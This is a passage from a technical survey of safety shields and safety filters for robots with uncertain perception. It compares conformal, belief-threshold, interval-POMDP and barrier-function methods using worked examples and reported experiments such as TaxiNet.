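Scarbro and colleagues tested their shield on a simulated version of the TaxiNet task, with a small wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. They placed the robot at random on a taxiway and recorded 5,500 camera images, each with the robot's true position. They used 60% of the images to train the network, 10% to validate it, 15% to calibrate the sets and 15% to test them. Five classes of distance from the centre line and three classes of heading give 15 states.

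At each step the robot moves forward and chooses to go straight, left or right, but with probability 0.1 it carries out one of the two actions it did not choose. It fails if it leaves the taxiway or turns too far. A robot that already points left fails if it turns left again, and any action it chooses may result in a left turn. So even with perfect perception, no policy can guarantee that the robot avoids failure, and a support-based shield would have no winning region. Scarbro and colleagues instead limit the risk of failure over a finite time.

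They calculated the results with a model checker, a program that computes a model's probability of reaching given states. They used the test images to measure how often each true state led to each set of predicted states, and the model drew its sets at those rates. The runs lasted up to 30 steps, with α at 0.05, 0.01 or 0.005 and p at 0.3, 0.2 or 0.1. At the strictest α, 0.005, the threshold was the fourth-highest of 825 calibration scores, so a few images determined how cautious the shield was.

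A lower α made failure less likely, but lowering either α or p led to more stuck states. At α = 0.05, the robot was more likely to complete its run than with an ordinary shield that trusts the network's best guess. At the two lower values of α, it was less likely to, because it usually got stuck.

These stuck states come from perception. A robot at the left edge that points left will leave the taxiway unless it turns right, while one that points right will turn too far if it turns right. If the set contains one state of each kind, the shield allows no action, although each state has a safe action of its own. A support-based shield plans ahead to avoid such sets, but the conformal shield does not because it treats each image separately. Scarbro and colleagues mention that a stuck robot could take another reading, but this helps only if whatever confused the network is gone.

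A run that gets stuck can no longer fail, so a low failure rate may only mean that the robot stopped early. In a later comparison, Scarbro and Mangal combined the conformal shield with a trained controller. They used the perception data from the taxiing study and runs of 20 steps. At the setting with the fewest failures, 12.5% of runs failed and 85.5% got stuck. Of the runs that did not get stuck, about six in seven failed. At the setting with the most completed runs, 25% were completed and about three-quarters failed.

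### Coverage is an average

The coverage statement averages over all states, and the dangerous ones may be covered much less often than the rest. The ledge camera's single reports are correct on 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 92% of steps, but at only 80% of ledges. Suppose its network gives accurate probabilities, which are 0.05 for a ledge after a "clear" report and 0.8 after a "ledge" report. With a large calibration set, the standard procedure gives these results:

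| Coverage requested | Set after "clear" | Set after "ledge" | Actual coverage | Coverage at ledges | Reward | Harm per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | clear | ledge | 92% | 80% | 1.8 | 0.004 |
| 95% | clear | ledge, clear | 96% | 80% | 1.8 | 0.004 |
| 99% | clear, ledge | ledge, clear | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 0 |

Raising the requested coverage from 92% to 95% does not make the robot safer. A false alarm scores 0.8 and a missed ledge scores 0.95, so the procedure covers the false alarms first. At 95%, it adds "clear" to the set after a "ledge" report, when the robot already slows down. To cover the missed ledges, the designer has to request more than 96%, and the robot then always drives slowly.

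The designer could calibrate each true state separately, so that coverage holds for every state. For the ledge robot, 95% coverage at ledges would again mean driving slowly everywhere. Separate calibration also takes more data. If the 825 calibration images of the taxiing study were spread evenly across the states, each state would have 55, enough to certify at most 55/56 = 98.2% coverage. Requiring 99% coverage would put every state in every set.

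Coverage also averages over steps at which the agent is stuck. Suppose α is 0.05, the agent gets stuck on half of all images, and every error falls in the other half. Then the set leaves out the true state on 10% of the images where the agent acts.

### Calibration data from another policy

The coverage statement holds only if the agent sees the same mix of images in use as in calibration. Scarbro and colleagues describe calibration data from an unshielded agent that acts at random, and in the taxiing study they placed the robot at random. A shielded agent visits states in different proportions. If the ledge robot is calibrated for 95% coverage on its usual terrain, then moves to terrain where half of all steps are near a ledge, its actual coverage falls from 96% to 90%, even though the camera's error rates have not changed.

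For this reason, Scarbro and colleagues present the guarantee for each step as a goal that they have not proved:

Pr(risk(s, a) ≤ p) ≥ 1 − α for any action a that the shield allows

They expect a proof to be straightforward if the calibration data come from the shielded agent's own runs. But those runs require a shield, and building the shield requires calibration data. They propose building a first shield from random data, using it to collect new data, recalibrating, and repeating. They leave open whether this would establish the guarantee, and they have no bound for a whole run. Even the guarantee for a single step would be optimistic, because the formula calculates risk as if perception were perfect from the next step on.

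Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the sets during use, making them larger after errors. Slides by Feng describe a planner that applies it to the predicted paths of pedestrians and recomputes a robot's winning region as the predictions change. The robot was safe more often than with the baseline methods, but it kept a greater distance from people and took longer in dense crowds. The method works there because the robot can soon see where each pedestrian went. A robot that misreads its own state needs another source of information about its true state, such as a second sensor, to correct its sets in the same way.

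## How can a shield use measured perception error rates?

A support-based shield doesn't account for how often the camera errs, so it makes the ledge robot drive slowly whether the camera misses one ledge in five or one in a million. If an engineer has measured the camera's error rates, the shield can use the robot's belief instead of just a list of possible states.

### A threshold on the belief

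The designer starts with an ordinary shield for an agent that knows its state, which lists the allowed actions for each state s. For an action a and a belief b, let φ(a) be the total probability of the states whose list includes a:

φ(a) = Σ b(s), summed over the states s with a in allowed(s)

A belief shield permits an action a if φ(a) ≥ β. At β = 1, it permits only actions that are on the list of every state still possible. The support-based shield applies the same test to a set of states. With a lower β, the belief shield can also permit an action that is missing from some states' lists, if those states are unlikely enough.

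The known-state shield for the ledge robot allows fast driving only on clear ground, so φ(fast) is simply the probability of clear ground. After one "clear" report it is 0.95. Suppose the robot stands still and takes a second picture of the same place, with independent errors, and the camera reports "clear" again. Bayes' rule then gives

(0.8 × 0.95²) / (0.8 × 0.95² + 0.2 × 0.2²) = 0.722 / 0.730 = 0.989

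| Reports about the same place | φ(fast) | Fast at β = 0.95? | Fast at β = 0.98? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "clear" | 0.950 | yes | no |
| "clear", then "clear" | 0.989 | yes | yes |
| "ledge", then "clear" | 0.543 | no | no |
| "ledge" | 0.200 | no | no |

With one picture per step and β = 0.95, the robot drives fast after every "clear" report and earns 1.8, with 0.004 expected harms per step. With two pictures per step and β = 0.98, it drives fast on 73% of steps and earns 1.73, with 0.0008 expected harms per step, a fifth as many.

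The threshold limits how often the agent takes an action that the known-state shield would have blocked, so it limits harm only indirectly. At β = 0.95, up to one in twenty of the robot's fast steps may be near a ledge, and a tenth of those cause harm. If every fast step near a ledge ended in a fall, the same β would allow ten times as much harm.

Slow driving is on the list for both states, so the ledge robot always has a permitted action, but other agents can get stuck. If an agent assigns equal probability to the two identical-looking rooms with opposite safe exits, each exit has φ = 0.5, and any β above 0.5 blocks both. Unlike a support-based shield, a shield that applies a threshold to the current belief does not plan ahead to avoid such situations.

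### Error rates from a limited sample

The belief is only as accurate as the error rates used to compute it. Suppose the engineer tested the ledge camera on 50 images of ledges and it missed 10. The estimated miss rate is 0.2, but the true rate could well be higher. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.34. Its upper end is the miss rate at which the probability of 10 or fewer misses in 50 images is 2.5%, and its lower end is the rate at which the probability of 10 or more misses is 2.5%.

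A cautious shield uses the least favourable rate in the interval. After one "clear" report, this gives

φ(fast) = (0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.337) = 0.918

The table repeats the calculation for a larger sample. It takes the false-alarm rate of 5% as known.

| Ledge images | Misses | 95% interval for the miss rate | Lowest φ(fast) after one "clear" | Lowest φ(fast) after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
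| 50 | 10 | 0.100 to 0.337 | 0.918 | 0.969 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.176 to 0.226 | 0.944 | 0.986 |
| Rate known exactly | – | 0.200 | 0.950 | 0.989 |

At β = 0.94, the shield lets the robot drive fast after one "clear" report if the engineer has labelled 1,000 images, but not if the engineer has labelled only 50. At β = 0.95, even 1,000 images are too few, and any larger number with the same share of misses would be too, because the exact rate only just meets the threshold. A second picture helps more than further labelling. Even with the 50-image estimate, two "clear" reports give the robot more assurance than one report would with the exact rate.

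A shield that treats the estimated miss rate of 0.2 as exact permits fast driving at β = 0.95, regardless of the sample size. If the true miss rate is 0.337, the robot causes 0.0067 harms per step instead of the expected 0.004.

### Interval POMDP shielding

Scarbro and Mangal turn this worst-case calculation into a general method. They model the agent as an interval POMDP, in which each perception error rate Z(o | s) has a lower and an upper bound instead of a single value. They assume that the transition probabilities are known, whereas Hamel-De le Court and colleagues put intervals on the transitions and assume that the state is known. The shield works in four steps:

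1. Take a shield for a known state. Scarbro and Mangal choose a set C of safe states and allow an action if it leads to a state in C with probability at least q.
2. Collect images with known true states, count the reports for each state, and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for every entry in the table of error rates.
3. While the agent runs, keep track of all the beliefs that are compatible with the history and the intervals.
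4. Permit an action only if φ(a) ≥ β for every one of these beliefs.

In step 2, the engineer wants all the intervals to be correct at the same time. Scarbro and Mangal divide the total permitted chance of error among the entries. The ledge camera's table has four entries, so 95% confidence overall requires 98.75% confidence for each interval. In the sample of 50 images, this raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 0.337 to 0.375 and lowers φ(fast) after one "clear" report to 0.910. The division is stricter than necessary here because the camera reports every ledge image as either "ledge" or "clear", so the two intervals in that row are always right or wrong together. Scarbro and Mangal acknowledge the general point and accept the extra caution.

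Step 3 is the difficult one. The prediction part of Bayes' rule is linear, so it turns a convex set of beliefs (one that contains every weighted average of its members) into another convex set. The update for the report then multiplies each predicted probability by an uncertain error rate and divides by an uncertain total, after which the set may no longer be convex. The number of extreme points also grows exponentially with the number of steps, because a different combination of interval ends can be the worst one for each state and report. The agent therefore cannot track the exact set for long.

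Scarbro and Mangal therefore keep a larger and simpler set, the envelope, defined by a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state. After each action and report, software computes the new bounds by solving two linear programmes per state, one for the highest possible probability and one for the lowest. Two techniques make the problem linear.

The first deals with the product u = yw, where y is a state's predicted probability, between L and U, and w is the probability of the report in that state, between w⁻ and w⁺. The program replaces the product with four inequalities, known as a McCormick envelope:

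u ≥ Lw + w⁻y − Lw⁻ and u ≥ Uw + w⁺y − Uw⁺

u ≤ Uw + w⁻y − Uw⁻ and u ≤ Lw + w⁺y − Lw⁺

Every true product satisfies all four inequalities, but so do some other values. If y lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and w between 0.7 and 0.9, then at y = 0.5 and w = 0.8, u can be anything from 0.39 to 0.41, although the true product is 0.40. The division needs no such approximation, because a change of variables called the Charnes–Cooper transformation rescales everything by the unknown total without changing the optimum.

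Solving one more linear programme per action gives the lowest φ(a) in the envelope. Because the envelope contains every belief in the exact set, this value can be below the exact set's minimum but never above it. The shield therefore never permits an action that the exact test would block, though it may block some that the exact test would permit.

### A two-state example

In the paper's worked example, the world has two states and does not change between steps. The agent's belief in state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. It receives a report whose probability is between 0.7 and 0.9 in state 1, and between 0.2 and 0.4 in state 2. With b for the old belief in state 1 and w₁ and w₂ for the two report probabilities, the new belief is

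b′ = b w₁ / (b w₁ + (1 − b) w₂)

It is lowest when b and w₁ are low and w₂ is high, and highest in the opposite case:

lowest: (0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.28 / 0.52 = 0.538

highest: (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.54 / 0.62 = 0.871

If the known-state shield allows an action only in state 1, the interval shield permits it at β = 0.5 and blocks it at β = 0.6. A shield that used the midpoint of every range would compute a belief of 0.727 and permit the action even at β = 0.7.

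The envelope is also cautious because it lets the error rates vary within their intervals at every step. Suppose the ledge robot, with its sample of 50 images, gets a "ledge" report and then a "clear" report about the same place. If the miss rate is unknown but constant, the probability of clear ground is at least 0.46. If the rate can change between pictures, the worst case combines a low miss rate for the first picture with a high one for the second, and the probability can be as low as 0.39. This protects the shield against error rates that drift within their intervals, but makes it stricter than necessary for a camera whose rates stay the same.

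Scarbro and Mangal measured how loose the bounds are on 200 simulated TaxiNet runs by comparing the lowest φ(a) in the envelope with the lowest φ(a) in a large sample of attainable beliefs. The average gap was about 0.05. The sample may have missed the most extreme beliefs, so the average looseness is at most about 0.05. When each sampled belief used one constant table of error rates for the whole run, the gap was 0.06.

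### What the shield guarantees

Suppose that the agent starts in C, takes only permitted actions, and that the intervals contain the true error rates. Then

Pr(the agent stays in C for H steps) ≥ (βq)ᴴ

At each step, the action is on the true state's list with probability at least β, and if it is, the agent stays in C with probability at least q. Multiplying these probabilities over H steps gives the bound. The condition on the intervals holds with the confidence chosen in step 2, which is a probability over the sample of labelled images, not over the run. If that sample is misleading, there is no guarantee for any run with that shield.

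The bound falls quickly. With β = 0.95, q = 1 and 20 steps, it is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so the shield guarantees only that about a third of runs stay safe. A guarantee of 99% over 20 steps would need β = 0.9995. The ledge robot that drives fast after every "clear" report gets through 100 steps without harm 67% of the time, while the bound for β = 0.95 is 0.6%. The bound is so low because it assumes that the agent takes a borderline action at every step and that every action missing from the true state's list takes it out of C. In the TaxiNet tests at β = 0.95, 66% of runs avoided failure.

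The formula has the same form as the bound for an absolute risk threshold, with βq in place of 1 − p. A tighter limit on whole runs would require a shield that accounts for past choices, like those Heck and colleagues build for agents that know their state.

The proof does not depend on how the agent picks among the permitted actions, so it also covers an agent that is still learning. But it requires exact transition probabilities, and it does not cover an agent that gets stuck and falls back on a blocked action.

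### Five shields on four tasks

Scarbro and Mangal compared five shields:

- A memoryless shield computes a belief from the latest report alone, starting from equal probabilities for all states.
- A single-belief shield uses the whole history but treats the measured error rates as exact.
- The envelope shield is the one described above.
- A sampling shield follows up to 500 possible beliefs, which it updates with 100 randomly drawn tables of error rates. It is cheaper than the envelope, but it can miss the worst belief and has no guarantee.
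- The support-based shield of Carr and colleagues uses no probabilities.

They tested the shields with controllers already trained by reinforcement learning without a shield. The results therefore apply to protecting a finished policy and don't show how the shields affect learning. Whenever a shield blocked the controller's choice, the agent took a random permitted action. For each run, they drew a table of error rates at random from within the intervals and kept it fixed throughout.

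TaxiNet is the taxiing task. In Obstacle, an agent crosses a grid with obstacles; in CartPole, it balances a pole on a cart; and in Refuel, it must avoid obstacles without running out of fuel. Runs lasted 15 to 30 steps. The table shows the share of runs that failed, followed by the share that got stuck, at whichever β led to the fewest failures.

| Shield | TaxiNet (16 states, 16 reports) | Obstacle (50 states, 3 reports) | CartPole (82 states, 82 reports) | Refuel (344 states, 29 reports) |
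|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 8.5%, 91.5% | 1%, 99% | 1.5%, 0% | 0%, 97.5% |
| Support-based | 9%, 91% | 1%, 99% | 1.5%, 0% | infeasible |
| Single belief | 35.5%, 15.5% | 16%, 52.5% | 1.5%, 0% | 0%, 84% |
| Sampling | 26.5%, 26.5% | 8.5%, 86% | 0.5%, 0% | 0%, 100% |
| Envelope | 25.5%, 21.5% | 5.5%, 80.5% | infeasible | infeasible |

On CartPole, a single perception report is almost enough to identify the state, and all the shields that could run did equally well. On TaxiNet and Obstacle, the memoryless and support-based shields rarely failed, but no run with either of them reached the end.

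The envelope shield failed less often than the single-belief shield on both tasks. On Obstacle, much of the difference comes from runs that got stuck and stopped early. Among the runs that did not get stuck, 28% failed with the envelope and 34% with the single belief. On TaxiNet, the figures were 32% and 42%.

The single-belief shield also performed better on TaxiNet with β = 0.90 than with 0.95. It failed in 36% of runs, about the same as before, but got stuck in only 1%. Compared with that setting, the envelope failed in about ten fewer runs per hundred but got stuck in twenty more.

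Even this gain is uncertain. Each figure comes from 200 runs, and each shield is shown at the best of nine thresholds, so some of the lowest failure rates are partly luck. The envelope's failure rate was 25.5% at β = 0.90 but 34% at the stricter β = 0.95. In another TaxiNet test, Scarbro and Mangal varied the width of the intervals and used error rates chosen to cause failures. At β = 0.90, the envelope's best result was 27% of runs failing and 19.5% getting stuck, compared with 29.5% and 0.5% for the single belief.

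In the main tests with deliberately harmful error rates, the envelope shield still failed less often than the single-belief shield, in 27% of TaxiNet runs against 37.5% and in 7.5% of Obstacle runs against 12%. Scarbro and Mangal searched for the rates most harmful to the envelope shield and reused them for the other shields, so the single-belief shield was not tested on the rates most harmful to it.

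The TaxiNet camera network gives a shield little information to work with, so many runs fail under every shield that lets the agent keep moving. A more careful calculation cannot recover the information the network has lost. In the test counts of Păsăreanu and colleagues, the network classified the aircraft's distance from the centre line correctly on only 62% of images, a lower rate than for its heading. It did worst on the two rarest position classes, which it recognised 25% and 36% of the time. Judging by the classes it confuses them with, these are the two outermost positions, where a wrong turn is most dangerous.

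### Choosing the threshold for completed runs

An engineer whose agent has to finish its task might instead choose the β that led to the most completed runs. At that β, the shares of runs that ended safely were as follows.

| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 36% | 9.5% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Support-based | 0% | 0% | 98.5% | infeasible |
| Single belief | 63% | 42% | 98.5% | 62% |
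| Sampling | 60% | 32.5% | 99.5% | 18.5% |
| Envelope | 53% | 31% | infeasible | infeasible |

The single belief now does better than the envelope on both tasks where the envelope can run. On Refuel, the memoryless shield, the crudest of them, does far better than the others, with 3% failures and no stuck runs at β = 0.5. That result may be due more to the controller than to the shield. The shields that use the history block nearly every action because the agent could be in danger, whereas the memoryless shield mostly seems to let the trained controller act. The comparison does not include a controller without a shield, so it cannot show whether the memoryless shield prevented any failures.

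### Comparison with conformal sets

A conformal shield needs prediction sets, which a table of error rates does not contain. For this comparison, Scarbro and Mangal therefore replaced the TaxiNet counts with data from the simulated camera of Scarbro and colleagues, keeping the same dynamics and controller. For each true state, they sampled the network's best guess for the belief shields, then sampled a conformal set consistent with that guess for the conformal shield, so both kinds of shield relied on the same reading. The failure rates are not comparable with those in the previous tables.

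| Shield | Fewest failures: failed, stuck, completed | Most completed runs: failed, stuck, completed |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 12.5%, 85.5%, 2% | 75%, 0%, 25% |
| Envelope | 32%, 46%, 22% | 32%, 46%, 22% |
| Sampling | 48%, 26%, 26% | 50%, 21%, 29% |
| Single belief | 47%, 15%, 38% | 47%, 15%, 38% |

The conformal shield got stuck in many runs, which Scarbro and Mangal link to its ignoring the history and giving every state in its set the same weight. The single belief completed the most runs. The envelope had fewer failures than the single belief, but only because it got stuck more often. Among the runs that did not get stuck, 59% failed with the envelope and 55% with the single belief. These differences could be due to chance. The paper reports 200 runs for each entry, but its confidence intervals for the belief shields match 100 runs.

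The test also assumes that conditions in use match those in calibration. It therefore leaves out an advantage of the belief shields. Unlike conformal coverage, their error rates stay valid when a shield changes which states the agent visits.

### Reweighting actions instead of blocking them

A threshold turns a probability into a yes or a no. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* keeps the probability and uses it to adjust the policy:

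new probability of a = π(a) × Pr(safe | a) / Σ π(a′) Pr(safe | a′)

where π(a) is the policy's original probability of choosing a, and the sum runs over all actions a′. A small logic program computes Pr(safe | a) from rules and from the outputs of a perception network. In the paper's example, the network gives a probability of 0.8 that there is an obstacle in front of a car, and accelerating into an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. A shield that needs yes-or-no readings would round the 0.8 up to a certain obstacle. It would also round a 0.4 chance of an obstacle down to none.

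According to the safety model, the adjusted policy is never less safe at the next step than the original, but the improvement can be very small. Suppose the ledge robot drives fast half the time. After a "ledge" report, driving fast is harmless with probability 0.92, and the adjustment lowers the probability of driving fast from 50% to 48%. If the robot always drives fast, the adjustment changes nothing, because no other action has any probability to increase. The method therefore also penalises unsafe policies during training. It gives no bound on the probability of harm, and it relies on the network's probabilities being accurate.

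Yang and colleagues tested the method on two grid games and a car-racing game, with perception networks that were more than 99% accurate. Agents trained with the method committed 24.5% fewer violations and earned 6.5% more reward than agents with a shield that rejects actions based on rounded readings. With perfect sensors, the reduction was 25.7%. The advantage was about the same without noise, so most of it probably comes from how the agent learns rather than from better use of uncertain readings. Even with perfect sensors, the rejecting shield caused 18% more violations in the racing game than no shield, because its sensors did not register the car's momentum.

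The method can look several steps ahead if the logic program describes future transitions, but *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) calls these transitions cumbersome to specify exactly. In one of the grid games, looking two steps ahead instead of one lowered violations by about a fifth. Looking further ahead is slow, though, and a single evaluation at four steps took 27 seconds.

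### When each shield is worth its price

The belief shields differ more clearly in computing time than in failure rate. On TaxiNet, one decision took 9.4 microseconds with the single belief, 21 milliseconds with sampling and 83 milliseconds with the envelope. An agent that acts ten times a second could only just use the envelope with 16 states, but not with 82 states.

Scarbro and Mangal recommend the single belief as the default among the shields that need little computation, and the results support this. It needs only slightly more computation than a memoryless shield and completed the most runs on the two tasks with ambiguous reports. Its weakness is that it relies on the measured error rates being accurate, so it suits a perception component with plenty of labelled images for every state, including the rare dangerous ones.

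The envelope suits small models with ambiguous reports and few labelled images, where a failure is much worse than a stop. It is a reasonable choice for an aircraft that can halt on the taxiway and call for help, but not for a drone that cannot stop in mid-air. It is the only one of the three with a proof for uncertain error rates, although (βq)ᴴ is uninformative for long runs unless β is very close to 1. Sampling came close to the envelope's failure rate on TaxiNet and is the fallback for models too large for linear programmes. On Refuel, however, it took 384 milliseconds per decision and, at its safest setting, blocked every run.

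If perception reports nearly identify the state, as on CartPole, the support-based shield takes no more computation at run time than tracking a single belief, and it rules out all violations provided its list of possible errors is complete. A conformal shield doesn't need a belief or a table of error rates, and it makes sense if the agent can stop often with little loss.

Better sensing may take less effort than any of these. The original version of Refuel gave the agent signals showing whether it had fuel left and whether it had crashed, and a trained controller solved it almost perfectly. Scarbro and Mangal removed both signals so that the shields would have room to improve safety.

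## How do safety filters for continuous control allow for estimation error?

The shields described so far work with a finite list of states and actions. A car or a robot arm has continuous positions, speeds and motor commands, so nobody can list its states. Engineers instead use a safety filter, which changes the controller's proposed command only as much as safety requires.

### A speed limit near a wall

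Suppose a robot drives straight towards a wall and must stay at least 1 m away from it. Its margin is the distance to the wall minus 1 m. The filter limits the robot's speed in metres per second to its margin in metres. At 2 m from the wall the robot may drive at up to 1 m/s, at 1.5 m it may drive at up to 0.5 m/s, and at 1 m it has to stop. Because the speed limit falls to zero at the 1 m line, the robot never crosses it.

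The margin is a simple control barrier function. In general, this is a function h of the state that is at least zero in safe states and negative in all others. The controller may choose only actions for which

rate of change of h ≥ −ψ(h)

where ψ is an increasing function with ψ(0) = 0. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all. For the wall robot, ψ(h) = h. A function qualifies as a control barrier function only if every safe state has an action that meets the condition. Many times a second, the filter looks for the permitted action closest to the proposed one.

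If the robot can only estimate its distance, with an error of up to 0.3 m, it may estimate 2 m and drive at 1.0 m/s when the true distance is 1.7 m, where the limit is 0.7 m/s. If the estimate stays 0.3 m too high, the robot crosses the line after 1.2 seconds. Subtracting the largest possible error from the estimated margin prevents this by lowering the permitted speed from 1.0 to 0.7 m/s.

| Constant error of the estimate | Final distance without the correction | Final distance with the correction |
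|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m too far | 0.7 m | 1.0 m |
| None | 1.0 m | 1.3 m |
| 0.3 m too near | 1.3 m | 1.6 m |

Random errors are no safer if the robot cannot reverse. Without the correction, it moves forward whenever the reading exceeds 1 m and stands still otherwise. It therefore creeps towards the wall until even the largest overestimate gives a reading of no more than 1 m, which again happens 0.7 m from the wall.

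### The measurement-robust condition

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extend this correction to other machines. They assume that h changes at the rate D(x) + K(x)·u, where x is the state and u the action. D is the rate of change without any action, and K is the effect of the action. The filter permits u if

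D(x̂) + K(x̂)·u − ε (L_D + L_ψ + L_K ‖u‖) ≥ −ψ(h(x̂))

Here x̂ is the estimated state, ε is the largest possible distance between x̂ and the true state, and ‖u‖ is the size of the action. L_D, L_K and L_ψ are the Lipschitz constants of D, K and ψ(h), which limit how much each function can change per unit of distance between states. The term containing ε is therefore the most that estimation error can reduce the margin by which an action meets the condition. An action that meets the condition at x̂ by at least this amount also meets it at the true state.

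For the wall robot, u is the speed towards the wall, D is 0 and K is −1 everywhere. Only L_ψ is nonzero, and it equals 1, so the condition reduces to a speed limit of h(x̂) − ε. On a floor that gets more slippery towards the wall, K would depend on position, and the L_K term would restrict strong motor commands in particular, because the robot could not be sure of their effect.

In some states no action satisfies the condition. If ‖K(x̂)‖ ≤ εL_K, the uncertainty about an action's effect is at least as large as the effect, so acting cannot help satisfy the condition, which then holds only if the machine would stay safe without any action. Motor limits can also rule out every action that satisfies the condition. At an estimated distance of 1.2 m, the wall robot has a margin of 0.2 m and an error bound of 0.3 m, so it would have to reverse at 0.1 m/s. If it has no reverse gear, it cannot satisfy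 the condition, but it can stand still, which is safe in front of a wall. A two-wheeled machine that has to keep balancing cannot simply stand still.

Dean and colleagues mention a common workaround: adding a slack variable that lets the filter violate the safety condition for a large penalty. The filter then always returns an action, but that action may be unsafe.

### How much data the bound needs

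The same condition shows how accurate the estimate has to be. A wall robot without a reverse gear is allowed to move only if its estimated margin exceeds ε. Since the estimate can be ε too low, the robot is guaranteed to be allowed to move only if its true margin exceeds 2ε. With ε = 0.3 m, it may stop as far as 1.6 m from the wall, as in the last row of the table.

To obtain ε, Dean and colleagues assume that the error of a model trained on labelled images obeys

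error ≤ Lr + σ/√n

where n is the number of training images taken within a distance r of the current state. The constant L limits how much the quantity being estimated differs between nearby states, and σ reflects noise in the labels. A larger r brings in more images, which averages out the noise, but those images are less relevant.

Suppose Lr is 0.1 m and σ is 1 m. To guarantee that the robot can move at a true margin of 1 m, the error must be below half that margin, or 0.5 m, which takes 7 nearby images. A margin of 0.6 m takes 26 images, and 0.4 m takes 101. At 0.2 m, no number of images is enough unless r is smaller. The engineer should therefore take most of the images close to the wall.

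The bound on estimation error has to hold in every state, but machine learning research usually reports average errors. Dean and colleagues connect it to a proven high-probability bound for only one class of regression methods. They also assume that every image identifies the state uniquely, which is not true in a building with identical corridors.

They tested the filter on a simulated Segway. Its barrier function works like the wall rule and limits the Segway's tipping speed in proportion to the angle it has left. In one test, they subtracted 0.2 from every measurement of the pitch angle. In another, a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the pitch and position. In both tests, the Segway left the safe set with an ordinary filter and stayed inside it with the robust one.

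The evidence is thin because each comparison shows only one run per filter. In the camera test, the largest error during the robust filter's run was 0.201, above the 0.2 that the filter allowed for, so the theorem did not strictly cover that run. Dean and colleagues also estimated the Lipschitz constants from a grid of states, which can miss the steepest point.

### Error bounds from conformal prediction

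Conformal prediction bounds the error without assuming anything about the network or the smoothness of the world. Here it gives an interval around the estimate, whereas Scarbro and colleagues use it to find a set of possible discrete states. The engineer ranks the distance errors on the calibration images and picks ε by the same rule as for those sets. With 99 images and α = 0.05, ε is the fifth-largest error. The error on a new image from the same distribution is then at most ε with probability at least 95%.

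A barrier function needs the error bound to hold throughout a run, so a guarantee for a single reading is too weak. If errors were independent from one reading to the next and each exceeded ε with probability 0.05, all of 100 readings would stay within the bound in only 0.6% of runs. The engineer can instead treat each run as one data point and use its largest error as the score. The resulting ε then bounds the error in every reading of a new run with probability at least 1 − α. This requires 99 calibration runs where 99 images were enough before. It also has the same circularity as calibrating a conformal shield, because the runs must come from a robot that behaves like the finished one, whose behavior depends on ε.

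Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, score predictions of a robot's future states by the largest weighted error across the time steps, with weights chosen on separate data. Errors often grow with the length of the forecast, and equal weights would make the interval as wide at the first step as at the last. Their method then computes all the states the robot could reach within these intervals and checks whether any are unsafe. It allows for unknown dynamics but assumes the robot reads its current state correctly. *Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) combines conformal bounds with barrier functions, also to handle unknown noise in the robot's motion.

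A conformal bound on perception error holds on average over states, so it can be too small in the dangerous ones. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey, describes a method that uses a fine grid of states and assumes that the sensor's output and the estimate change continuously. Suppose an engineer calibrates the wall robot separately at points 10 cm apart, and its estimation error changes by at most 0.5 m per metre. No position is more than 5 cm from a tested point, so adding 2.5 cm to the bound covers the positions in between. Accurate readings far from the wall then no longer offset large errors close to it. But the engineer again has to assume smoothness, which an abrupt change such as the edge of a shadow can violate.

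### Barrier functions over beliefs

A safety filter that uses a single error bound ε has to guard against rare large errors at every moment. A robot that tracks its belief can instead weigh large errors by their probability. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* represents the belief with a particle filter, which keeps a list of N possible states called particles. The particle filter moves each particle according to the robot's dynamics. After each measurement, it redraws the list so that states that fit the measurement well appear more often.

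The safety filter ranks the particles from safest to most dangerous. It permits an action only if the action meets a barrier condition for each of the safest p particles, where the same conformal rule sets p. With 99 particles and α = 0.05, p is 95, so the filter ignores the four most dangerous particles. If the wall robot moves without random disturbances, its speed limit is then the margin of the particle fifth closest to the wall.

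Earlier belief filters limited the probability of being unsafe at each moment, but the probability of being unsafe at some point during a run can be much higher. Suppose there are 100 equally likely states, and at each of ten moments a different one lies in the unsafe region. The robot is unsafe with probability 1% at every moment, but it enters the region in 10% of runs. The newer filter therefore records the lowest value of h that each particle has had since the last measurement, so a particle that was briefly unsafe keeps its low rank after leaving the region.

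This gives a guarantee for the whole interval between two measurements. Over M intervals,

Pr(safe throughout) ≥ (1 − α)ᴹ

With α = 0.01 and five measurements a second, the guarantee for a ten-second run is 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%. To guarantee 99%, the designer has to set α to 1 − 0.99^(1/50), about 0.0002, and use nearly 5,000 particles, the fewest for which the conformal rule gives a finite bound. (The paper prints this formula with the permitted failure probability, 0.01, in place of 0.99. That is presumably a slip, because it would allow an 8.8% risk in each interval.)

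The proof, adapted from a 2023 paper by Yang, Pappas and colleagues on control with uncertain sensors, requires that the particles are independent samples from a correct belief, that a permitted action always exists, and that a new measurement never turns a safe belief into an unsafe one. The last assumption cannot hold in every run. If 1% of the particles are in the unsafe region and the belief is correct, the robot is there in 1% of cases, and an accurate measurement will reveal it. No such case occurred in the tests.

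### Making the robot look for information

A filter that protects nearly all the particles can bring an uncertain robot to a halt. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* therefore adds a controller that reduces the uncertainty. It measures uncertainty by the radius of a ball around the average particle that contains the true state with a chosen probability. A network trained by reinforcement learning estimates W, the effort still needed to shrink this ball to a target size. At each measurement, the controller has to choose an action for which

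expected next W ≤ c × current W

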